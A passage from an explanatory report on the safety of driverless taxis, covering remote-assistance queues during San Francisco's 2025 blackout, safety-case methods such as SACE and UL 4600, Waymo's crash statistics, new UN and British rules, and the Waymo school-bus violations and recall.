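The signal also takes time to travel. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares seven companies and finds average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. It treats these differences as a serious risk. At Waymo's typical delay for staff abroad, a car moving at 25 mph travels about 5.6 metres during the signal's round trip. That half-second would matter a great deal to someone steering the car, but hardly matters when a stationary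 car needs advice. The wait for a free person can be hundreds of times longer, and none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars request help.

Remote staff also make mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, although all seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice to drive into a solid object because it can check for the object independently. But if it requested help because its software could not determine whether a junction was safe to cross, it has no sound basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

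When a vehicle asks for remote help, the link may fail or nobody may answer. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe in that case, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can pull off without the help it asked for.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and cars stood waiting in streets that were already congested. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped short of a junction with their hazard lights blinking, and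 others stopped in the middle while drivers swerved round them.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and that Waymo took almost an hour to respond to one call. Waymo told a state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA's count is also small, at least three cars, but those cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

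Waymo had introduced the confirmation check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. One car waiting for an answer at a dark junction causes little trouble, but hundreds waiting at the same time for a shared pool of staff created a hazard. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

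### How many requests can a team answer?

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Only the US-based event response team among them could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo has not disclosed how many staff were free to help cars in San Francisco, so the rest of this example is illustrative.

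Suppose 20 people answer requests from 800 cars, and each request takes one minute to answer. The team can answer 20 × 60 = 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request every four hours, so the team receives 200 requests an hour and each person is busy for ten minutes of every hour.

Then the lights go out. Each moving car reaches ten dark signals an hour and asks for confirmation at one in four of them. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would make 800 × 2.5 = 2,000 requests an hour, 800 more than the team can answer. The queue grows, but waiting cars make no new requests, so it stops growing once the cars still moving make only 1,200 requests an hour:

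1,200 ÷ 2.5 = 480 cars moving, and 320 standing still

With 320 cars waiting and 1,200 answers an hour, each car stands for 16 minutes.

| Situation | Requests an hour if all cars kept moving | Answers an hour | Cars standing still | Wait for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 200 | 1,200 | 3 | 1 minute |
| Power cut | 2,000 | 1,200 | 320 | 16 minutes |
| Power cut, two minutes per answer | 2,000 | 600 | 560 | 56 minutes |
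| Power cut, cars ask at one signal in ten | 800 | 1,200 | 13 | About 1 minute |

Even a team with six times the capacity it normally needs is overwhelmed. The result also depends heavily on how long each answer takes, and answers are likely to take longer on a dark, jammed street than on an ordinary afternoon.

Hiring enough people for the worst day would leave most of them idle on all other days. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In the table this clears the queue, but it also removes a check that somebody once considered necessary, so the company needs evidence that the cars decide correctly without it. Alternatively, one remote person could confirm the power cut for a whole district, which would answer part of the request from every car there.

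An operator can also take its cars off the road. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Parking the cars works best early, while there is still space at the kerb, so an operator should decide beforehand how long the queue for remote help can get before it does this. An assessor needs to know the ratio of remote staff to cars and the longest waits for help. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give that ratio or to say how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

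### Long quiet periods and sudden demands

*Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) summarises an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As machines take over more of the work, their operators intervene less often and so need more training. The paper adds a paradox from Hancock (2021). Supervising an autonomous system, as Uber's safety driver in Tempe did, is monotonous and dulls attention, but a crisis demands a quick and skilled response.

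Alexander and colleagues call it the control-room problem, after the nuclear and chemical plants where it is best known. They expected it to affect unmanned aircraft in particular. Pilots and air traffic controllers stay practised because they are constantly doing something, whereas the supervisor of a drone that flies itself has a job more like a plant operator's. They hoped for new ways of sharing control that would keep people continuously involved and awake.

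Johnsen and Park report that people can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a critical situation. The figure comes from accidents, published research and discussions with experts, mostly about industry and transport, and is not a measured average for taxis. A person who only has to confirm that a junction is clear needs far less time. The figure is still a good reason not to rely on a supervisor for a problem that is both urgent and unfamiliar. At 25 mph a taxi covers about four miles in ten minutes, so it must first reach a state in which it can safely wait that long for the person's help.

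Remote assistants who answer requests from many cars have more varied work than someone watching a single machine, but they have to cope with sudden changes in workload. In the illustrative power cut, they go from ten minutes of work an hour to sixty, and the unusual cases arrive along with hundreds of routine ones. Johnsen and Park therefore advise designers to assess boredom as well as overload.

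Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, leave their desks for breaks, may not use personal devices at work and can report fatigue without penalty. These measures address tiredness and distraction, but they do not give staff practice in handling a crisis. Cruise staff abandoned the company's written plan for serious incidents on the night of the crash because, one of them told Quinn Emanuel, it was "too manually intensive". A drill would probably have exposed this problem. An operator can also rehearse a power cut by replaying a day's requests to an ordinary shift in one hour and timing how long the last car waits.

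## Making and judging the case that the system is safe

A taxi company that has searched for hazards, tested its cars and chosen their fallbacks must still persuade others, such as regulators, insurers or its own directors, that it has done enough. It does this with a safety case, which *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that the same reasoning will be scrutinised again in any liability case.

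### What goes into the case

A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) would require one that explains why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims. It proposes two reports, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about its use. This division makes sense for driverless taxis, because a manufacturer can show that a taxi requests help at a traffic light that is out, but only the operator can show that enough people will be available to respond.

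Suppose the company claims that its taxi obeys an officer who overrules the traffic lights. The argument might be that the taxi will obey if it detects the officer, reads the signal, remembers it and ranks it above the lights. The evidence might be 500 successful runs on a test track with actors in uniform. An assessor could object that the same actors appeared in the training images. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, meaning a reason the claim could be false even though the evidence is genuine. In an honest safety case, the company records the defeater next to the claim, along with what it did about it.

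Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and the evidence at the bottom, which makes unsupported claims easy to find. However, the diagram does not improve the evidence, and a neat layout can hide how little thought went into the argument. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

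### SACE and UL 4600

The University of York, where McDermid and colleagues work, developed SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method with eight phases that a team repeats as the design changes. The entries for the officer's junction are illustrative.

| Phase | What the team has to show | At the officer's junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | It has described the surroundings and scenarios correctly | The description includes officers |
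| 2. Hazardous scenarios | It has found the scenarios that could lead to harm | A bus hides the officer |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Its plan for staying safe covers normal, difficult and faulty conditions | The taxi waits if it loses sight of the officer |
| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements put the plan into effect | At most 0.02% of responses are wrong |
| 5. Design | The design meets the requirements | The detector gets its own share of that limit |
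| 6. Hazardous failures | It has controlled the effects of failures and wrong outputs | The detector labels the officer as a pedestrian |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | The machine stays safe outside the surroundings described | A passer-by directs the traffic |
| 8. Verification | Tests and simulation confirm the rest | Actors direct the taxi on a track |

The team uses the documents from each phase to fill in a ready-made argument pattern. The completed patterns together form one safety case, with AMLAS supplying the part about learned components. Two further analyses connect the levels. The first identifies errors in how the system perceives its surroundings that could lead to a dangerous decision. The second identifies decisions that would be wrong even if perception were perfect. Waymo's car in San Antonio, which detected the flood and drove on, seems to have made a decision of the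 second kind.

The patterns can lead a team to claim too much. The top claim in phase 1 is that the operating context "completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation", which nobody can demonstrate for a city street. Phase 7 partly makes up for this because it starts from the assumption that the machine will sometimes leave its defined operating context, including when handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

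UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, drafted under Koopman's lead and first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL. SACE sets out a team's work in order, whereas UL 4600 is more useful for checking the result. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address, from machine learning to maintenance, along with things that teams often forget and kinds of argument that are usually bad. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements meant to show when a claim stops being true while the system is in service.

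UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and no minimum number of test miles. McDermid and colleagues note that the standards in this field generally set goals and describe methods of assessment only in broad terms. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also means that two competent assessors could disagree about the same case. A buyer who sees that a product "conforms to UL 4600" therefore knows that a certain kind of argument exists, but still has to read the argument to judge it.

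*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) presents patterns for a newer kind of system, cars that take instructions from their users, and applies them to SimLingo. The patterns are useful because such instructions create their own hazards, but a safety case built around them would need separate evidence about the rest of the system's behaviour, such as how SimLingo responds to pedestrians walking in its lane.

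### One claim, argued step by step

The hardest claim for the taxi company to justify is that its taxis handle unforeseen situations with acceptable risk. A short argument for this claim might have four steps.

| Step | Evidence the company could offer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of situation are rare | A Good-Turing estimate from the test log | The log omits events that nobody noticed |
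| Few of them are dangerous | A review of the new kinds met in testing | The rarest kinds may be the worst |
| **The taxi detects them in time (weakest step)** | The monitor's results on test scenes | The scenes are ones that somebody thought of |
| The fallback then prevents harm | Track tests and drills for remote staff | Many taxis may need help at once |

Illustrative numbers show how much depends on detection. Suppose each taxi meets a new kind of situation every 25,000 miles, and one in 50 of these will cause serious harm unless the taxi falls back safely. The monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and the fallback works in 95% of the cases it catches. The rate of serious harm is then:

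1/25,000 × 1/50 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.000000116 per mile

This is one case every 8.6 million miles, so the claim holds if the company's limit is one every 5 million miles. But if the monitor catches only half of the dangerous situations, the rate rises to one case every 2.4 million miles and the claim fails. The monitor has to catch at least 79% of dangerous situations for the claim to hold.

Results on invented or collected scenes are poor evidence for that figure. The monitor that Adejumo's team trained did much worse on new groups of scenes than on new versions of familiar ones. Better evidence would come from the fleet's first encounter with each new kind of situation, before engineers retrain anything. However, such encounters are rare, and if a test fleet meets 400 new kinds, only about eight will be dangerous. Even a monitor that catches all eight could have a true catch rate as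 low as 69%. To support the figure, it would need to catch 13 in a row, which would take about 16 million miles of driving at these rates.

The company can make the argument depend less on its weakest step. If it keeps the taxis to streets where new kinds of situation turn up half as often, the monitor needs to catch only 53% of the dangerous ones. If the company answers every doubt by offering a better monitor, an assessor should ask why it has not adopted this or a similar restriction.

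### Three standards of proof

The limit of one case in 5 million miles is a numerical risk target. Such a target sets a limit that everyone can understand and lets a company divide the permitted risk among components. Harper and Caleb-Solly give three reasons to doubt it when a machine works in unbounded surroundings, where nobody can list everything it might meet. First, a single hazard missing from the list makes the calculation invalid. Second, tests can rarely confirm rates as low as regulations demand. Third, if an event never occurs in simulation, engineers cannot tell whether it is rare or the simulator cannot produce it.

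They prefer to argue that the developer has reduced the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase from British health and safety law. The developer must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable, that no better practicable means existed, or that the cause of harm lay outside the scope of the undertaking. Good intentions do not count, because the evidence must be independent of the people who produced it. In practice, the developer needs to search thoroughly for hazards and safety measures, and analyse the costs and benefits of each measure.

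The duty to do what is reasonably practicable has an advantage over a numerical target. If the taxis already meet their target, but a week's programming would make them retain an officer's last instruction, the duty gives the company a reason to do that work even though the target does not.

It still has the problem of completeness, though, because a developer who has to show "exhaustive coverage of potential hazards" faces much the same difficulty as one who needs a complete list for a calculation. Harper and Caleb-Solly concede that this may be impossible in unbounded surroundings, and hope at least to show that analysts considered every category of thing, if not every instance. They also accept that a risk may still be too high after a developer has done everything practicable, and they leave it to legislators to set that limit. For example, a café robot that scalds one child a week would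 be unacceptable even if nobody knew how to improve it.

The third standard compares the machine with a careful and competent human driver. British courts use this standard to decide whether somebody drove carelessly. It works well for judging decisions that depend on context, because an assessor can apply it to a single event without statistics. For example, a careful and competent driver would not enter a flooded road at speed or overtake a police car that is weaving across a freeway to hold traffic back.

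Nobody has defined this driver precisely. The three models of safe driving that Xiao's team used sometimes differed on whether a collision was avoidable. The comparison is also of little use for hazards that no single driver creates, such as hundreds of taxis waiting at dark traffic lights.

| Standard | What the company must show | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical target | Harm is rarer than a set limit | Gives a clear ceiling | Omits hazards that nobody listed |
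| So far as is reasonably practicable | No further reasonable measure was available | Demands cheap improvements even when the risk is low | The remaining risk may be too high |
| Careful and competent driver | The machine drives at least as well as this person | Can judge a single event | The driver is hard to define |

A company can use all three: the target to decide when the risk is too high to operate at all, the practicability test to decide when it may stop improving, and the imaginary driver to judge each scenario.

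### Does a low crash rate settle the matter?

The best reply to concern about rare failures is a record of real driving. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Counting crashes regardless of fault, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

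By Waymo's count, the 95% reduction corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, or one every 4.7 million miles, and Waymo's cars had about three. Chance alone could not plausibly explain this gap, but a count as small as three makes its exact size uncertain. If the human baseline is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

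Waymo's researchers calculate the human baseline from police-reported crashes and each state's figures for miles driven. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched the human data to the driverless cars by vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) describe a further adjustment for where the cars drive within those locations.

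This adjustment can change the result a great deal. As an illustration, suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that drives four-fifths of its miles downtown should be compared with 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. If the fleet has 1.7 crashes per million miles, its crash rate is slightly higher than the human rate without the adjustment and half the human rate with it. The adjustment is fair, but anyone checking the 95% figure has to check this step too.

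Independent research supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, analysed federal crash data from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human*. The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* treats the limitations of the data as the more important lesson, because the study compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human ones. Quartz (2026) reports another reservation from analysts, which is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand.

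Another objection is that the baseline is an average that includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it does not prove that a car matches a careful and competent driver. But the objection makes little difference on these figures. If careful drivers had only half as many serious crashes, about 29 over this distance, the autonomous cars' three would still be 90% fewer.

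The record is weaker for deaths and for individual cities. At the average US death rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles, a distance over which the five-city average implies about two serious crashes. The figures also stop in June, so they don't cover the newer software that some of the cars recalled in November were running.

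None of this overturns the main result that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have. That result is strong evidence that rare failures have not, so far, cancelled out the benefits of eliminating drunk and drowsy driving. Anyone who argues that driverless taxis are too dangerous in general has to address this evidence.

A low average injury rate doesn't show that a repeated failure of one kind is safe, though. Waymo's eleven entries into closed freeway lanes in October and November injured nobody, so they don't raise the injury rate. Suppose, again for illustration, that the fleet enters a closed lane once every 5 million miles and one entry in 50 seriously injures a road worker. That would add about one serious crash in 270 million miles, raising the total from three to four and lowering the headline figure from 95% to 93%. Hardly anyone would notice the change,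 but all the added risk would fall on road workers, who may never have taken a robotaxi.

The failure is also known, and the company can prevent it by keeping its vehicles off freeways until the repair works. The company cannot use the average to show that this precaution is unreasonable. Under the practicability test, the company would have to explain why it had not kept them off. A careful and competent driver would not have entered the lanes.

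Defenders of the technology can reply that restrictions can also lead to deaths. If Waymo's estimate is right, its cars avoid one serious crash for every 4.9 million miles they drive in place of people, so withdrawing the whole fleet because of one fault could do more harm than good. This is a good argument against withdrawing the fleet, but a much weaker one against suspending freeway trips, because the cars can still drive on other roads.

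### What the new United Nations rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules take two forms because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and that those countries recognise one another's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template for a wider group, including the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

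UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force about a month later, but the binding one has not. The United Nations (2026) circulated it on 30 July as draft Regulation 185, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

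Both texts centre on the safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, evidence that its simulations are credible, a recorder for safety data, and a process for monitoring its vehicles and reporting serious events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes some of the draft template's performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS), such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The template has no numerical performance requirements.

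Much therefore depends on who reads the case. Under the binding regulation, a government approval authority reads it before the vehicle goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may gain chapters on safety cases and roadworks, and is taking comments until July 2027.

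Authorities will audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover "reasonably foreseeable" conditions. For unforeseen conditions, safety depends on the fallback, the monitoring and the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises UN working documents, lists a British proposal for draft guidance that would require a system to have a strategy for responding to instructions from police and similar officials, including an instruction not to overtake. The strategy may rely on remote staff or on letting the officer drive. A manufacturer that followed this guidance would at least have had to consider the weaving police car on the Bay Area freeway.

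Another proposal in the same set, from SAE, would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was. This is sensible for trivial faults, but a company could use it to argue that eleven harmless lane entries in many millions of miles are too rare to matter. California acted without waiting for an injury. An assessor should insist that the severity analysis include harm the workers could have suffered, as well as any they did.

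Some of the rules are still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs summaries of the October 2026 meetings include a British list of requirements that have no matching method of assessment. Japan asked how to regulate end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. A SACE-style case is also harder to write for such systems, since there is no clear boundary between errors in perception and errors in decision.

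### Britain and aviation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 grew out of a review that the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission began in 2018. Under the Act, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that using these vehicles makes roads in Great Britain safer.

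A crash rate does not distinguish between the two aims, because a fleet could make the roads safer overall while driving worse than a careful person at roadworks. Under a statement written to serve both aims, the overall improvement should not excuse the worse driving at roadworks. The Act also makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, so that a passenger does not take the blame. In 2025 the government said it would bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

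Aviation has moved more slowly on machine learning because its existing standards are stricter. Developers of flight software normally trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they cannot do this for the parameters of a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance" as a substitute, in which developers justify their data, training process and the performance of the finished model. Its 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not machines that act without human oversight. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI.

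The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates models whose parameters stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, and favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. Neither document gives the maker of a delivery drone a settled way to certify a learned crane detector, so the maker should agree with the regulator on what would count as proof before collecting the training data.

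## Checking in service whether a repair worked

Engineers write a safety case before their machine has encountered most of the conditions it will face in service. When the machine fails in a way they did not predict, they have to repair it and then find out whether the repair worked. That can take a long time, because a rare failure may not recur for months even if the repair did nothing.

| Step | What the company does | Common mistake |
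|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers incidents, near misses and complaints | Counts only crashes and fines |
| Find the cause | Replays the logs and sorts events by how they came about | Stops at the first cause that explains some of them |
| Restrict | Decides whether the machine may keep meeting the situation | Waits until it knows the cause |
| Change | Alters the software, the training data or the instructions to remote staff | Repairs only the recorded cases |
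| Test | Runs the new version on old failures and on ordinary driving | Checks only that the old failures have gone |
| Watch | Compares recurrences with the number of encounters | Counts recurrences alone |

### Which measures warn early

In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children get on or off, and drivers generally have to wait until it has finished. Before releasing a repair to a driverless car's software, engineers can replay recorded encounters with school buses through it and count how often the car would drive on too soon. This can give the earliest warning that the repair has failed. Once the software is in service, engineers can see from the logs within days how often cars passed a stopped bus or braked late for one. Requests for remote help are also an early measure, especially when the remote operator's answer contradicts what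 the car's detector registered.

Citations for passing a bus illegally arrive weeks later, and only where somebody has a camera. Injuries come too late to serve as a warning, and their absence is weak evidence that a repair worked, since most cars that pass a bus illegally will not hit anyone.

Each count of violations needs a matching number of encounters, because ten violations in 1,000 encounters are far worse than ten in 100,000. When NHTSA investigated Waymo over school buses, its letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), requested the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered and an explanation of how incidents lead the company to restrict its operations.

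### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report of this incident prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

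The clearest record comes from Austin, Texas, where all 519 of the school district's buses have cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Austin ISD's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem, but Waymo declined.

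Waymo had already changed its software by then. It told NHTSA in its recall report that its engineers had noticed in October that cars were passing school buses more often. They traced this to a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had been present for some time, but a release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road.

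On 30 October a Waymo committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. It reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped driving at school hours and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the November software.

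Violations continued after the remedy date, and the AI Incident Database lists one on 1 December. That month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January Austin's count had reached 24.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January violations also involved a remote worker. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather, an empty Waymo met an oncoming school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

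The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" after a fourth human driver had passed the bus. The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it. Nobody crashed, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The November repair was meant to stop the software from prioritising traffic flow over staying stopped for a bus. It would not have prevented this violation, in which the car stopped correctly and then acted on a person's mistake. The company could instead keep the car stopped whenever its own detector registers an extended stop arm, or require a second person to agree before it moves. Either rule would sometimes leave a car waiting beside a bus with a broken arm, but that is a minor drawback.

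### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

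Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March".

The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before 17 November 2025, and almost a year passed between that date and the query. If, for example, there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the 36 school weeks that followed, the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.8. But the repair was supposed to end the behaviour, so each later incident still needs an explanation.

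Waymo's reply is also compatible with NHTSA's finding, because the later incidents may have happened mainly between November and March, and some further change may then have worked. NHTSA can check this from the dates and software versions, which the public does not have.

### Why a repair may not generalise

A repair can work on the recorded cases and still fail on others of the same kind. Waymo's November correction dealt with cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too soon. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. There may also have been more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour in its recall report, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations, though not every violation leads to a citation. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to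 Education Week (2026). If any of those happened in the spring, the August software cannot have caused them.

Koopman speculates that Waymo moved to end-to-end machine learning, which he expects to handle ordinary driving better but to be harder to correct in rare cases. Waymo's explanation suggests a narrower change in prediction. Koopman also counts the recall as a second failed repair, but the recall's remedy was the November software, so the recall record shows only one repair.

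Engineers can test for this weakness by holding some incidents back. They might develop a repair from the Austin videos and try it on the Atlanta incident, where the car came from a side street. If it fails there, the repair probably fits only the details of the Austin cases. Engineers should also vary the bus's position, the light, the children's movements and the remote worker's answer. A parking lot with seven buses covers differences between buses, but not a child running across a busy road. With a heavy tail of rare cases, a company that repairs one recorded version at a time may never repair them all.

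A repair can also change behaviour elsewhere. The school-bus fault arose this way, when a change to prediction altered the effect of a feature that had not caused this behaviour before. A repair that makes a car less likely to move near buses might also make it fail to make room for an ambulance, or wait for ten minutes behind an empty bus parked with its hazard lights on. The tests therefore need cases in which driving on is right, and the company should report both violations and failures to move when the car should. Otherwise it could report zero violations with cars that stop for every large yellow vehicle.

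### How many buses without a recurrence?

The limits of 3 ÷ n after no events and 4.7 ÷ n after one event also apply to repairs, but n is now the number of independent encounters with the situation the repair was meant to fix.

As an illustration, suppose that a fleet's cars illegally passed one in every 1,000 stopped school buses before the repair, and that the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses in a school week.

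| Claim about the rate | Encounters needed with no recurrence | School weeks | Encounters needed with one recurrence | School weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has fallen | 3,000 | 1.5 | 4,700 | 2.4 |
| It has fallen by at least 90% | 30,000 | 15 | 47,000 | 24 |
| It has fallen by at least 99% | 300,000 | 150 | 470,000 | 235 |

Two weeks without a recurrence can therefore support the claim that the repair had some effect. Showing that the problem is almost gone takes more than four school years, and the software will change many times in that period.

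The table also assumes that the old rate is known exactly and that every encounter is alike. If only one encounter in 50 involves a car coming from a side street, 30,000 encounters include only 600 of these. Even if the fault recurs in none of them, the rate for side streets could still be as high as 1 in 200, five times the original average. The company should therefore count each important kind of encounter separately. It should also be wary of crediting the repair for a good month after a bad one. Companies tend to make repairs after a cluster of incidents, and some clusters are partly chance, so the next month would often have been better anyway.

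The Austin figures cover too short a period to prove that the rate of violations fell. The district's count rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 in mid-January, which is about one a week if three of those weeks were holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected 7.5 violations in five school weeks, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 24% of the time.

Waymo's claim of no citations since March is much stronger evidence, if it is complete. It covers roughly 20 school weeks, in which the old Austin rate would have produced about 30 violations. Chance cannot explain a fall from 30 to none. But citations would also stop if the district issued fewer of them or Waymo's cars avoided the buses, so NHTSA also needs the logs and the number of encounters.

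Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for how often each meets a school bus. Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made the cars better than people in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman replies that Austin had 24 violations from a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, and puts the figure for human drivers at about 1%. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi drives for much of the day and so meets many more buses than a private car. His other figure, which is harder to dismiss, is that about 98% of the people cited in Austin in the first semester were not cited again that semester. Waymo's cars share their software, so a violation by any of them after the update is closer to a repeat offence than to a first one.

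### Repairing the car or keeping it away from buses

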